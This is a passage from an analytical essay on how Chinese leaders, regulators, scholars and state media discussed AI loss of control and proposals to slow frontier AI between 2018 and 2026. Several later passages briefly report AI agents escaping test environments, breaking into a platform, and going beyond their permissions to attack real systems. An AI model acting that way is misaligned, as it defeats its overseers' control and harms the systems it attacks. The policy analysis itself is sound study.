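Several specialists tried to trace the phrase's origin. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, writing in DigiChina's forum, found similar mechanisms in the 2021 "Ethical Norms" and in February's emergency plan. ChinaTalk's contributor thought it resembled documents that the new China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated in Paris that winter. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. One of its priorities was to set early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic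 or existential risks to humans". If Xi's staff took the idea from there, they kept the warning system but left out the reference to catastrophic or existential risks. However, the phrase uses ordinary terms from disaster management. Xue Lan, who introduced the association in Paris, had lectured the Politburo on that subject in 2019.

Another phrase took on a different meaning when Xi used it. Scott Singer thought Xi had borrowed "global public good" from the statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that Xi said "international" (*guoji*), not "global" (*quanqiu*), and that he was describing the benefits of AI, while the scientists had been describing AI safety. Xi may have taken the phrase from the scientists, but his paragraph is about sharing the technology with developing countries and leaves out their argument that governments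 should pay for safety research.

### What specialists made of it

Singer and Helen Toner disagreed about how much was new in April 2025. Singer expected regulation to follow soon, because Xi had listed concrete measures. Toner pointed out that Xinhua's report did not mention large language models, agents or AGI, although all three had become common subjects since 2018. She also thought the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, showed little special interest in them, because he is an expert in computer vision. ChinaTalk's contributor saw the choice differently, noting that the only two scientists to have briefed the Politburo on AI had both spoken publicly about its risks.

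Other contributors to the forum barely discussed safety. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the session as a reply to American restrictions on chips and thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China hoped to win by using AI across the economy, without racing towards AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought the leaders would accept AGI if it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

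Triolo and Loke describe most of the speech better than Singer does, given how Xi's six paragraphs are divided. Wagner and Zhou seem about right that Xi was amplifying an existing position on risk. A whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a document, but nothing in it shows that the leaders had discussed machines escaping control.

The measures that followed were more modest than Singer expected. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that by late 2025 the legislature had added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating new legal requirements, and a standards body had issued guidelines for AI emergencies that only briefly mentioned frontier risks. The government had therefore begun to build the emergency system Xi had asked for, but mainly for dangers other than frontier risks.

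### Before and after the session

Chinese experts had been more explicit than Xi for months. After TC260 published its first framework, the journal *China Information Security*, which a government cybersecurity centre oversees, printed several commentaries on it, including one on how to prevent the loss of human control. In another, experts from the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. On 3 April, three weeks before the session, Lu Chuanying told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk was more critical than AI's risks to national and military security.

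Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was closer to Xi in rank and vocabulary. In his *Qiushi* essay, ten days before the session, AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change, and he called its development "explosive". A minister could evidently write about AI's dangers before Xi used his new wording, but Chen did not go beyond the 2018 phrase.

The session's clearest effect was to provide a new quotation, which Zhang Xin used to introduce a list of risks including loss of control. In July, Premier Li Qiang again opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said that people should always control AI. Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of 2024.

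That conference is better remembered for Hinton, who was visiting China for the first time. On 26 July he compared developing AI to raising a tiger cub as a pet. The owner must either make sure the grown tiger will never want to kill them or get rid of it. Hinton thought nobody would get rid of AI, so he wanted governments to cooperate on training it not to take over, even if they competed on everything else. The day before, at the Shanghai meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, he, Andrew Yao and others had signed a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control.

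When Stephen Hawking warned a Beijing audience about loss of control in 2017, he spoke by video at a technology industry event. Hinton spoke in person at a state-backed conference that the premier had opened, which is a rise in status. That rise is harder to attribute to the April session, because Shanghai had already given Yao a similar platform in 2024 and Hinton had addressed the Beijing Academy's conference by video in 2023.

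The setting of Chinese warnings was also changing. In late 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report that warned of loss of control and risks to "even human survival" as AI approaches superintelligence. According to Concordia AI, they released it at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zhang Bo had used the word *shikong* at the same conference in 2022, but for a milder problem.

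### Who read the foreign essays?

A much larger audience was reading about superintelligence in translation. Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays, recorded how each one presented its subject, and estimated how many people read the coverage of each essay.

| Essay | What it argues or describes | Chinese items found | Estimated readership | Where it appeared |
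|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | America should stay ahead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Technology and financial outlets |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | The same kinds of outlets, and a state-backed think tank |
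| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a race between America and China | More than 20 | Probably over 1 million | The same kinds of outlets, the state-owned news site The Paper, and Zhihu |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 | Probably over 1 million | The same kinds of outlets, The Paper, and Zhihu |

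Sina Finance, the investment site Xueqiu, *21st Century Business Herald* and the Chinese financial news provider Wall Street News covered all four essays extensively. Duff thought the best coverage came from AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts about AI with millions of followers each. AI Era published its summary of Amodei's essay a day after the original. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about "AI 2027" had nearly 200,000 views and those about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000.

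The readership figures are rough. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and WeChat doesn't show exact counts above 100,000, so views are hardest to estimate for the most popular posts. Someone who opened three articles about "AI 2027" is also counted three times. About 85% of the items took no position on what they described, which is weaker than endorsing it. Still, some readers were plainly frightened. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in a car seconds from going out of control, with those in the back still discussing where to eat. Ding had also compared AI to a car, but in his version the driver still had brakes.

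Official cues explain little of this readership. "Superintelligence Strategy" came out in March 2025 and "AI 2027" in early April, both before the Politburo session, yet "AI 2027" received more than three times as many articles. Their subjects are a better explanation, since a story about runaway machines is more entertaining than a theory of deterrence that is mostly about China and America. Duff suspected that the DeepSeek releases had also increased interest. More than a million people could read about losing control of AI even though The Paper and the think tank were the only state-affiliated institutions to cover the texts.

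The coverage left out politics more often than extinction. Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between China and America, a central theme of all four essays. That included 60% of the items on "AI 2027" and 18% of those on Amodei's essay. Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff attributed such cuts mostly to editors and contributors acting on their own, partly because their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics.

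### *Shikong* enters Xi's vocabulary

In January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies, Xi told officials to prepare for new risks such as *jishu shikong* (技术失控), "loss of control of technology", along with ethical failures and misuse of data. *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, quoted the sentence that September. The commentator Zhang Xin had already listed all three risks in 2025, attaching *shikong* to Xi's earlier warning before Xi used the word himself. All three are stock phrases, so the overlap does not show that Xi's speechwriters had read Zhang.

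The CAC applied the idea to products in May, when it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines say that developers should get better at discovering, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Reuters reported that they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and software vulnerabilities. Such a failure could happen in ordinary use, for example if an agent deletes the wrong files and ignores the command to stop. The agencies probably found this risk easier to agree on because it does not require superintelligence.

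Xi then gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. It was his first time attending in person, according to Vaid (2026) in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*. The full text of the speech is public in Chinese and English, unlike his Politburo speeches on AI. Early in the speech, Xi asked the audience four questions, the first of which was, in the official English version, "How to get along with thinking machines?"

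The other three were about security when algorithms help make decisions, ethics, and the gap between rich and poor countries. At the 2017 roundtable in Shanghai, Yu Hai had dismissed fears of AI by arguing that machines had no consciousness. Xi's question, by contrast, was based on the premise that machines can think, although he asked about living with them rather than surviving them.

The second of the four proposals that followed was about risk. Xi called for attention to AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which others translate as "intrinsic and derivative". He repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", much as his 2023 initiative had. He ended by opposing countries that stretch the concept of national security or put their own security above that of others, so this proposal,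 too, was partly directed at Washington.

"Inherent" and "derivative" are also the names of two of the three risk classes in the second version of TC260's framework, published ten months before the speech. The technical terms appear to have passed from the standards committee to the general secretary. Both words are common, so the match could be a coincidence, but it is closer than most of the supposed borrowings from scientists.

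Near the end of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施), in the official translation. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi did not describe how loss of control might happen.

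| Date | Occasion | Xi's wording | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Politburo session on AI | "Potential risks"; "secure, reliable, and controllable" | A general formula |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI "always remains under human control" | People as the ones in control |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | 前所未遇风险挑战, risks "never before encountered" | A paragraph on risk, with three kinds of safeguard |
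| January 2026 | Politburo session on future technologies | 技术失控, "loss of control of technology" | The word *shikong*, for technology in general |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference | 防范失控, "forestall loss of control" | The word *shikong*, for AI, in a public speech |

The English text makes Xi sound more concerned with safety than the Chinese does. He said that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重), but the translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In the same sentence he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had compared AI to a runaway wild horse.

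Arcesati was unsure whether Xi shared the concerns of AI safety researchers. A day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay that treated human control more broadly, as people keeping their own judgement and power. But Arcesati thought "inherent" risks might refer to flaws in models' design, and that the wording could reflect a growing worry about unpredictable behaviour. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected stricter testing of models before release and continued support for open-source AI.

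Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group offered a simpler explanation for the change. While Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as somebody else's problem. By 2026 Chinese models were approaching the frontier, and the government wanted to lead on global rules, so it also had to show that it understood other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. This explanation accounts for the timing well, and it doesn't depend on scientists having persuaded officials.

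### How the keynote was repeated

State media covered the speech heavily but seldom focused on loss of control. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), consists mostly of the four questions and does not mention human control. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), an edition of state television's current affairs programme "Topics in Focus", was devoted to the speech.

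Two days after the keynote, Xinhua published a long commentary headed with Xi's words on risk. Its four reporters quoted him on human control and on preventing loss of control (*shikong*), and wrote that China was working to stop runaway AI from harming human welfare. Their examples, however, were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misused data. Under the subheading about human control, they listed China's existing rules on deepfakes and generative AI. The commentary made clear that *shikong* was an approved concern but did not explain what it was. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, concentrated on openness, data security and cyberattacks in an article for *Beijing Review* that month.

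The effect on quotation is especially clear in *People's Daily*. On 16 June, a month before the keynote, its theory column ran an essay on AI and national security that opened with Xi's words from 2018. An essay on cybersecurity on 4 November began with the question about thinking machines, and on 1 December the theory column ran an essay on safe and controllable AI that opened with Xi's words from July. The newspaper was already publishing on AI's risks before the keynote, but its contributors switched to a newer quotation once one existed.

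Some of the more adventurous work was ready before Xi spoke. Researchers at Fudan University released a report on the ethics and risks of artificial superintelligence, CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), at a forum of the same conference on the day of his keynote, so they must have written it earlier. Six days later, Caixin ran an article on how AI governance could resolve the paradox of "one-click shutdown". Xi had not raised this practical question about control, although TC260 had recommended "one-click control" the year before.

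### The regulator and the security minister, September 2026

The CAC was more specific than Xi. At a press conference for National Cybersecurity Week, it named five AI risks, including loss of control when advanced models escape the sealed environments where developers test them, according to *China Outlines Five Major AI Security Risks and Agent-Based Threat Escalation*. This is a brief, machine-written summary and a weak source for exact wording. Concordia AI confirms the main point, reporting in the headline of its 10 September brief that China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

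Chen Yixin returned to AI on 13 September, the day before TC260 released the third version of its framework. In 2025 he had given AI a paragraph, and now he gave it a whole essay, in the CAC's own magazine. He listed six risks:

- hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours
- American models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos
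- foreign spies collecting data, and Chinese users leaking it
- countries that use their lead in AI to hold others back
- damage to social governance from opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility
- the use of AI in war

None of the six risks on Chen's list is loss of control. Nearly all involve a person or a foreign state misusing AI, which an intelligence minister would be expected to notice. The closest he came was a warning that outsiders could take over the device permissions of popular open-source agents. Chen is far senior to the members of TC260, and within two days he and the committee had published quite different accounts of what makes AI dangerous. Even after Xi's keynote, a minister was evidently not obliged to list *shikong*.

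*China Cyberspace* also described a concrete case in its September review of China's cybersecurity work. The magazine said that an AI agent had broken into the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later admitted the agent was its own out-of-control (*shikong*) model. In the magazine's account, restrictive American models refused to help, and an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu resolved the crisis. Its other example was also about OpenAI, although a British government institute had found in August that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, could get around its test environment, as Reuters reported. State media could now discuss a real case of AI escaping control, most conveniently one involving a foreign company.

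The most substantial article of the autumn was an analysis by Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Xinhua's newspaper published it on 28 October, and it had little to do with Xi's wording. Hu wrote that recent incidents did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. But in the Academy's own tests, some advanced models went beyond their permissions and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu explained that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting the network, and that a model may recognise a risk and carry on anyway.

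Hu proposed independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models, new tests whenever a model gains tools or permissions, a system for reporting incidents, and human approval for actions involving money, important data or industrial equipment. The article does not quote Xi. It draws on the summer's incidents and the Academy's experiments, so it might well have appeared without the keynote, although the keynote can only have made it easier to publish.

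## "Not developing is the greatest insecurity" and calls to slow AI

Hu Naying's proposals would make companies test their models more, but would not stop anyone from building them. Several other Chinese experts who take loss of control seriously also do not call for a slowdown. A common slogan against slowing down is "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a speaker can answer a warning that AI is unsafe by saying that China would be insecure without it, and seem to be discussing the same thing.

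### Zhou Hongyi and the pause letter

The idea is older than the debate over AI. In May 2014 Xi told an Asian security summit in Shanghai that, for most Asian countries, development was the greatest security. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, made the earliest known use of the negative version about AI on 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter became news.

Two state newspapers reported Zhou's remark that afternoon. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, took it from his Weibo post. Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quotes him as saying that he worked in security but firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Liu's report describes the danger as failing to develop large language models in particular, while the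 Global Times quote refers to development in general.

Zhou added that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early for them to worry about the risks. He also thought AI's evolution no longer depended on anyone's will, in which case a pause would fail whether or not it was a good idea. His company was developing a large model, so he had a commercial reason to want the work to continue. The quantum researcher Jin Xianmin also opposed the letter, telling the Global Times that human civilisation should be able to move forward.

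Zhou's position was in line with existing policy, since the science ministry had promised in February to keep supporting AI. But he was not repeating the Politburo's instructions, because he spoke four weeks before it first mentioned general AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China saw itself as behind after ChatGPT and put economic growth first. By 2024, policy advisers often attributed the idea behind the slogan to the Party.

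The slogan did not stop people from arguing for a pause in 2023. *China Daily*, whose website carried Zhou's dismissal of the letter, endorsed a pause four days later. In May, Zeng Yi told a *Wen Hui Bao* reporter that the threat from AI was as important as climate change and possibly more urgent (Shen, 2023). He said generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks.

### The argument for building first

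People who hold this view think that a country without advanced AI of its own depends on the goodwill of countries that have it. They have a good example from June 2026, when the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models for everyone who was not American, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all customers. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on the models would have had no say.

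The same reasoning applies to defence. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed American models that find software vulnerabilities among the dangers facing China. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), his response included stronger Party leadership, better risk monitoring and more domestic technological capacity, but not slowing down. A country that cannot build such models would find it harder to discover and repair the same vulnerabilities first.

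A country that falls behind could also lose influence over the rules. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, called AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. If the leading country writes the safety rules, it can favor its own companies, and a country that paused early would have little to bargain with.

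American politicians make much the same argument about China. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that a moratorium on AI would cost the United States its competitive edge. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears Americans argue that their country must slow down but cannot unless China does, and that China won't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from slowing down together but each fears doing so alone.

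Sheehan told Thompson that the dilemma was real, but doubted that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive advantage. He said specialists in nuclear security had a hard time accepting the idea of such an advantage. If they are right, being some months behind is less dangerous than the slogan implies.

### What the slogan does not answer

Few supporters of a slowdown have asked anyone to stop developing AI. The Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and by Zhou's own estimate, Chinese companies would have remained below that level throughout the pause. The slogan is therefore a weak argument against a temporary limit on the largest models, though it is a strong one against demands that China give up AI.

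It also assumes that whoever builds an AI system will be able to use it. A powerful model that its operators can control might well make a country safer, but one that nobody can control gives its owner no protection, and the country that built it may be the first to suffer.

China's industrial policy is partly compatible with a limit on frontier AI development. SCSP reports that the government's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Factories and offices could do much of this with existing models. Officials may still expect adoption to depend on steadily improving models, but a pause in training the largest ones would disrupt this plan less than it would disrupt a company racing to build superintelligence.

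A more common Chinese reply is that safety and capability should advance together. This also has official precedent in Xi's April 2016 speech on internet policy, in which he said that security was the precondition of development, that development guaranteed security, and that the two should move forward in step. Supporters of the slogan can quote the second point, and critics can quote the first. Zeng told Shen that each advance in AI technology required an advance in thinking about ethics and safety. Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law" of 2024 expresses the same idea, and his laboratory has since used it in a framework that marks dangerous levels of capability with "yellow lines" and "red lines".

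This position may lead to a pause, although it sounds much milder. If safety research falls behind and cannot be sped up, developers have to delay capability work to keep the two level. Zhou Bowen avoided that conclusion by asking for more safety research, which does not require any company to give up its competitive position.

Some Chinese companies have accepted limits in practice. Concordia AI reported in September and October 2026 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot had made its Kimi model less useful for cyberattacks, and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. A staged release lets a company delay general access to a model without calling it a slowdown.

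Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that he thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then use the results. A company with that plan could sincerely agree that safety should keep pace with capability and still do little safety work itself. It would also have a reason to want American laboratories to continue their work.

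### Sceptics before the officials, June to August 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. It proposed that leading laboratories in several countries should be able to slow down or pause together, if each could verify what the others were doing. It argued that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less.

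Thirteen days later, researchers at the Fudan University centre that would soon publish a report on superintelligence replied with a long critique. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) focuses on whether a pause could work. It argues that inspectors can look for missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders would hardly notice a better algorithm. No independent organisation exists to do the checking, and models might go through several generations before governments finished negotiating. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would also remain outside any agreement.

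The objection about start-ups is the weakest, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion in one funding round. The other objections are harder to dismiss, and Anthropic itself had admitted that AI would be more difficult to verify than nuclear weapons.

The Fudan researchers were also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before its report and released two advanced models five days after. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had not signed the 2023 pause letter. Anthropic had also reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. The researchers thought this weakened its authority to ask the world to stop. They quoted several Western critics, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

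Chinese academics were making a detailed case against a pause three months before any official commented on the subject. They did not present the proposal as a plot against China or argue that AI could never escape control, though they quoted critics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated how close AI was to doing so.

Over the same weeks, Altman, Anthropic's executives and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said publicly that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that these statements received some coverage in mainstream Chinese media but prompted no official reply or major policy debate.

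State media were already becoming more critical of Anthropic. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, asked how a company that believed it was saving humanity had become a symbol of overreach, surveillance and hegemony. It cited the industry ministry's recent accusation that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, sent data about users' location and identity abroad without their consent.

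### "Fear-mongering" and a "Cold War script"

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He described the dangers of unrestrained AI development and a plan for slowing it, which he said would eventually require cooperation with China. He also wrote that America's ability to slow down would depend on its companies' lead over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

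Two days later a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about calls by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk to slow AI development. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper good global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's English-language *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

The Chinese wording was broader. In Xinhua's Chinese report, Guo said that spreading "threat narratives of all kinds" (散播各种威胁叙事) served nobody's interests, which became "AI threat narratives" in the headline. An editor who read only that headline could take it as disapproval of anyone who called AI dangerous. Foreign readers were more likely to connect the reply with China. ABC News' headline, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), does not mention a slowdown.

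The broad interpretation is hard to defend, because on the same day TC260 published the third version of its safety framework, which contains its own warnings of catastrophe. One state body can contradict another, but Chinese officials were clearly not treating every warning about AI as fear-mongering.

State newspapers attacked the essay at greater length. A Global Times commentary said the essay looked like a "voice of reason" on safety but was a "Cold War script" that concealed measures to contain China. The newspaper also interviewed three researchers for a separate report. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes them as making the same case in softer words. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while asking for restrictions that would slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian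 of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

Xiang had found a real difficulty in the essay. Amodei reasoned that a company can risk slowing down only if it is comfortably ahead. This is coherent from an American point of view, but Chinese companies would have to accept permanent second place before anyone negotiated with them.

On 16 September the Global Times went further with *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese commentators argued that the American companies asking for a slowdown and the American officials refusing one both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it carried on. Li Yong, who studies international trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not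 given them an overwhelming lead.

Li came closest to treating loss of control itself as a pretext. Qi's article ends by repeating Guo's statement almost word for word, which makes it one of the clearer cases in 2026 of a writer following an official cue. But the Fudan researchers had already explained the suspicion of Anthropic's motives in June, and the official reaction mainly added the accusation of containment.

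Despite the harsh language, the two governments talked about AI's risks. Xi visited Washington later that month. According to SCSP, the White House announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow AI down, and President Trump said that leaving AI "exactly where it is" was China's position too.

### Scepticism or rejection?

Some foreign observers concluded from the official reaction that China had rejected cooperation on AI safety. Sheehan and Zhuang disagreed in their November study, after looking beyond the foreign ministry to state media editorials, the technology and business press, and conversations with members of China's AI policy community.

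They found that the official responses overwhelmingly criticized how Amodei and others talked about China, and only lightly touched on slowing down. This did not surprise them. They argued that when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will always respond to the attack. Much of the coverage in the business and technology press was fairly factual. Articles reported what each American executive had said and described the different camps.

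The Chinese sceptics mostly questioned Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Sheehan and Zhuang compare this with the response in the United States, where many people had the same doubts. They call these doubts scepticism to distinguish them from rejection. Someone who doubts that a pause can be verified might change their mind if engineers found a way to verify it, but that would not persuade someone who thinks China must never slow down.

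Some influential members of China's AI policy community privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. This is the most important finding in the study and the hardest to check. People who talk to an American think tank may be more internationally minded than their colleagues, or may say what they think their visitors want to hear. Still, Sheehan has followed Chinese AI policymaking for years, and he and Zhuang were careful to add that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

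These experts may have been interested in a slowdown privately but cautious in public because supporting one carried some professional risk. It is equally possible that they had not made up their minds, since many people discuss a policy privately long before they are willing to endorse it in print.

### The Hong Kong forum, December 2026

On 30 November Amodei and Altman published new essays and revealed that their companies had slowed some of their work. Two days later, several of China's best-known AI advisers discussed the subject at a forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises their remarks from a *South China Morning Post* report.

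Gao Wen, who had co-written the 2021 warning about an intelligence explosion, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hinder AI with restrictions because of "one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. He had warned about the same systems in 2021, so he had not abandoned his earlier view. The exception may be a large one because, according to Faisal, the panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement.

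Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, pointed out the main problem with this approach, which is that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If they can't tell, regulators can't restrict only the dangerous systems. Regulators would have to slow a wider group of models until someone had tested them, or accept that they would sometimes act too late.

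Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted the speed of AI progress to depend on evidence and market forces, not on the heads of a few companies. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of innovation. But an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. A similar rule for AI would delay some models, which is fairly close to what Amodei was asking for.

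### How far could a Chinese author go?

The cases from 2023 and 2026 suggest that the response depended on what a person asked for and who had asked first:

| Position | Closest case | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | TC260's framework, September 2026 | The regulator itself published it |
| All leading laboratories should pause | Zeng Yi, 2023 | *Wen Hui Bao* printed his reasons, and he later helped to lead China's AI safety institute |
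| Companies should slow down together | American executives and employees, June and July 2026 | Some Chinese news coverage and no official reply |
| Companies should slow down, and Washington should restrict China | Amodei, September 2026 | Criticism from the foreign ministry and state media |
| China should slow down alone | None known | Untested |

Chinese authors were clearly allowed to warn of catastrophe in 2026. The sharpest change came between July and September, when the request to slow down stayed much the same but Amodei attached it to an attack on the Party and a demand for tighter chip controls. This was probably the most dangerous part of the subject, because a Chinese author who supported his September essay would have seemed to side with someone who wanted to keep China behind.

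The comparison is not a clean test, however, because Amodei's essay was more prominent than the June report, and Altman and Musk backed it within days. Xi was also about to visit Washington, which gave reporters a reason to ask the foreign ministry about the essay. In December, Gao and Gong objected to slowing development as such, without relying on the accusation of containment. Senior advisers evidently prefer not to slow down even when a proposal does not insult the Party. Their preference would discourage a young researcher from arguing for a pause, but does not forbid it.

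An author who wanted to argue for a joint slowdown could cite official statements. China's ambassador to the United Nations had said in 2023 that people needed to be able to press a stop button, and Xi's July keynote linked faster development with the need for measures against loss of control. Neither of them had proposed slowing down.

It is unclear whether anyone in mainland China made that argument publicly after 14 September. None of the Chinese experts quoted by Qi, Stan and Faisal did, but the Global Times chose most of them, and English-language news is a poor place to look for dissent. Supporters of a slowdown would more likely have written on WeChat or Zhihu. Someone still needs to properly search those platforms, and the leaked orders collected by China Digital Times, for posts that appeared in the second half of September and then vanished. Until then, the lack of known deletions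 is weak evidence of what the censors allowed.

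## Telling repeated slogans from real debate

Chinese authors who warn about loss of control often use the same official phrases as authors who say nothing of substance about it. By late 2026, the phrase "always under human control" could introduce a detailed safety proposal or serve as filler in a speech. Counting texts that contain such phrases would therefore exaggerate how much people were debating the danger.

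### Declaring agreement

When a Chinese leader introduces an official phrase, officials have to show where they stand, a practice called *biaotai*, roughly "declaring one's position". *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Howard Wang, 2025) describes a call and response in which officials repeat the leader's phrase word for word. Those who disagree seldom object openly, but they may stay silent or use a rival phrase. Before the 2022 Party congress, at least nine provincial Party chiefs wrote long articles praising Xi (Amber Wang, *Officials vie to offer pledges of loyalty to Chinese President Xi Jinping*). The directors of the CAC had pledged their loyalty before the 2017 congress (Ye, *China's cybersecurity chiefs pledge total loyalty to leadership under Xi*).

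Party leaders know that some of this repetition is empty. Xi has said that officials can't stop at memorising concepts and phrases, and an editor at *People's Daily* called on them to oppose "false loyalty". But officials still have a strong incentive to echo their superiors. One local official told the scholar Xueguang Zhou that a report describing plenty of work was no good if it didn't mention the tasks superiors had assigned.

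The best-known study of this language is Michael Schoenhals's *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992). Schoenhals drew on the idea of a "performative utterance", a sentence that performs an act when someone says it, such as a promise. According to HuffPost's *Tiananmen and China's Philosophy of 'Struggle'*, he found that the Party's choice of words often signalled or created relationships of power. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* quotes him calling formal language "a form of power managed and manipulated by the state". According to Brødsgaard's (1994) review of the book, formal language mostly helps people who are already powerful.

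Brødsgaard doubted that public phrases reveal much about what anyone in China thinks, because people there talk differently in private and leaders presumably do too. The same doubt applies to discussion of AI. A possible example is the policy advisers who privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in slowing AI.

How often a phrase appears in the Chinese press is a poor guide to whether writers believe it. In 2014 Xi began trying out phrases that made security equal to economic development, which the Party had ranked first since 2002. The phrase that eventually prevailed was an "integrated approach to development and security". Howard Wang found it 40 times in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. He infers that other leaders resisted the change until 2020 and then endorsed it together. The jump shows when the phrase became official, but it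 is little evidence that journalists had changed their minds about security. A similar jump in mentions of *shikong* after Xi's keynote in July 2026 would be just as ambiguous.

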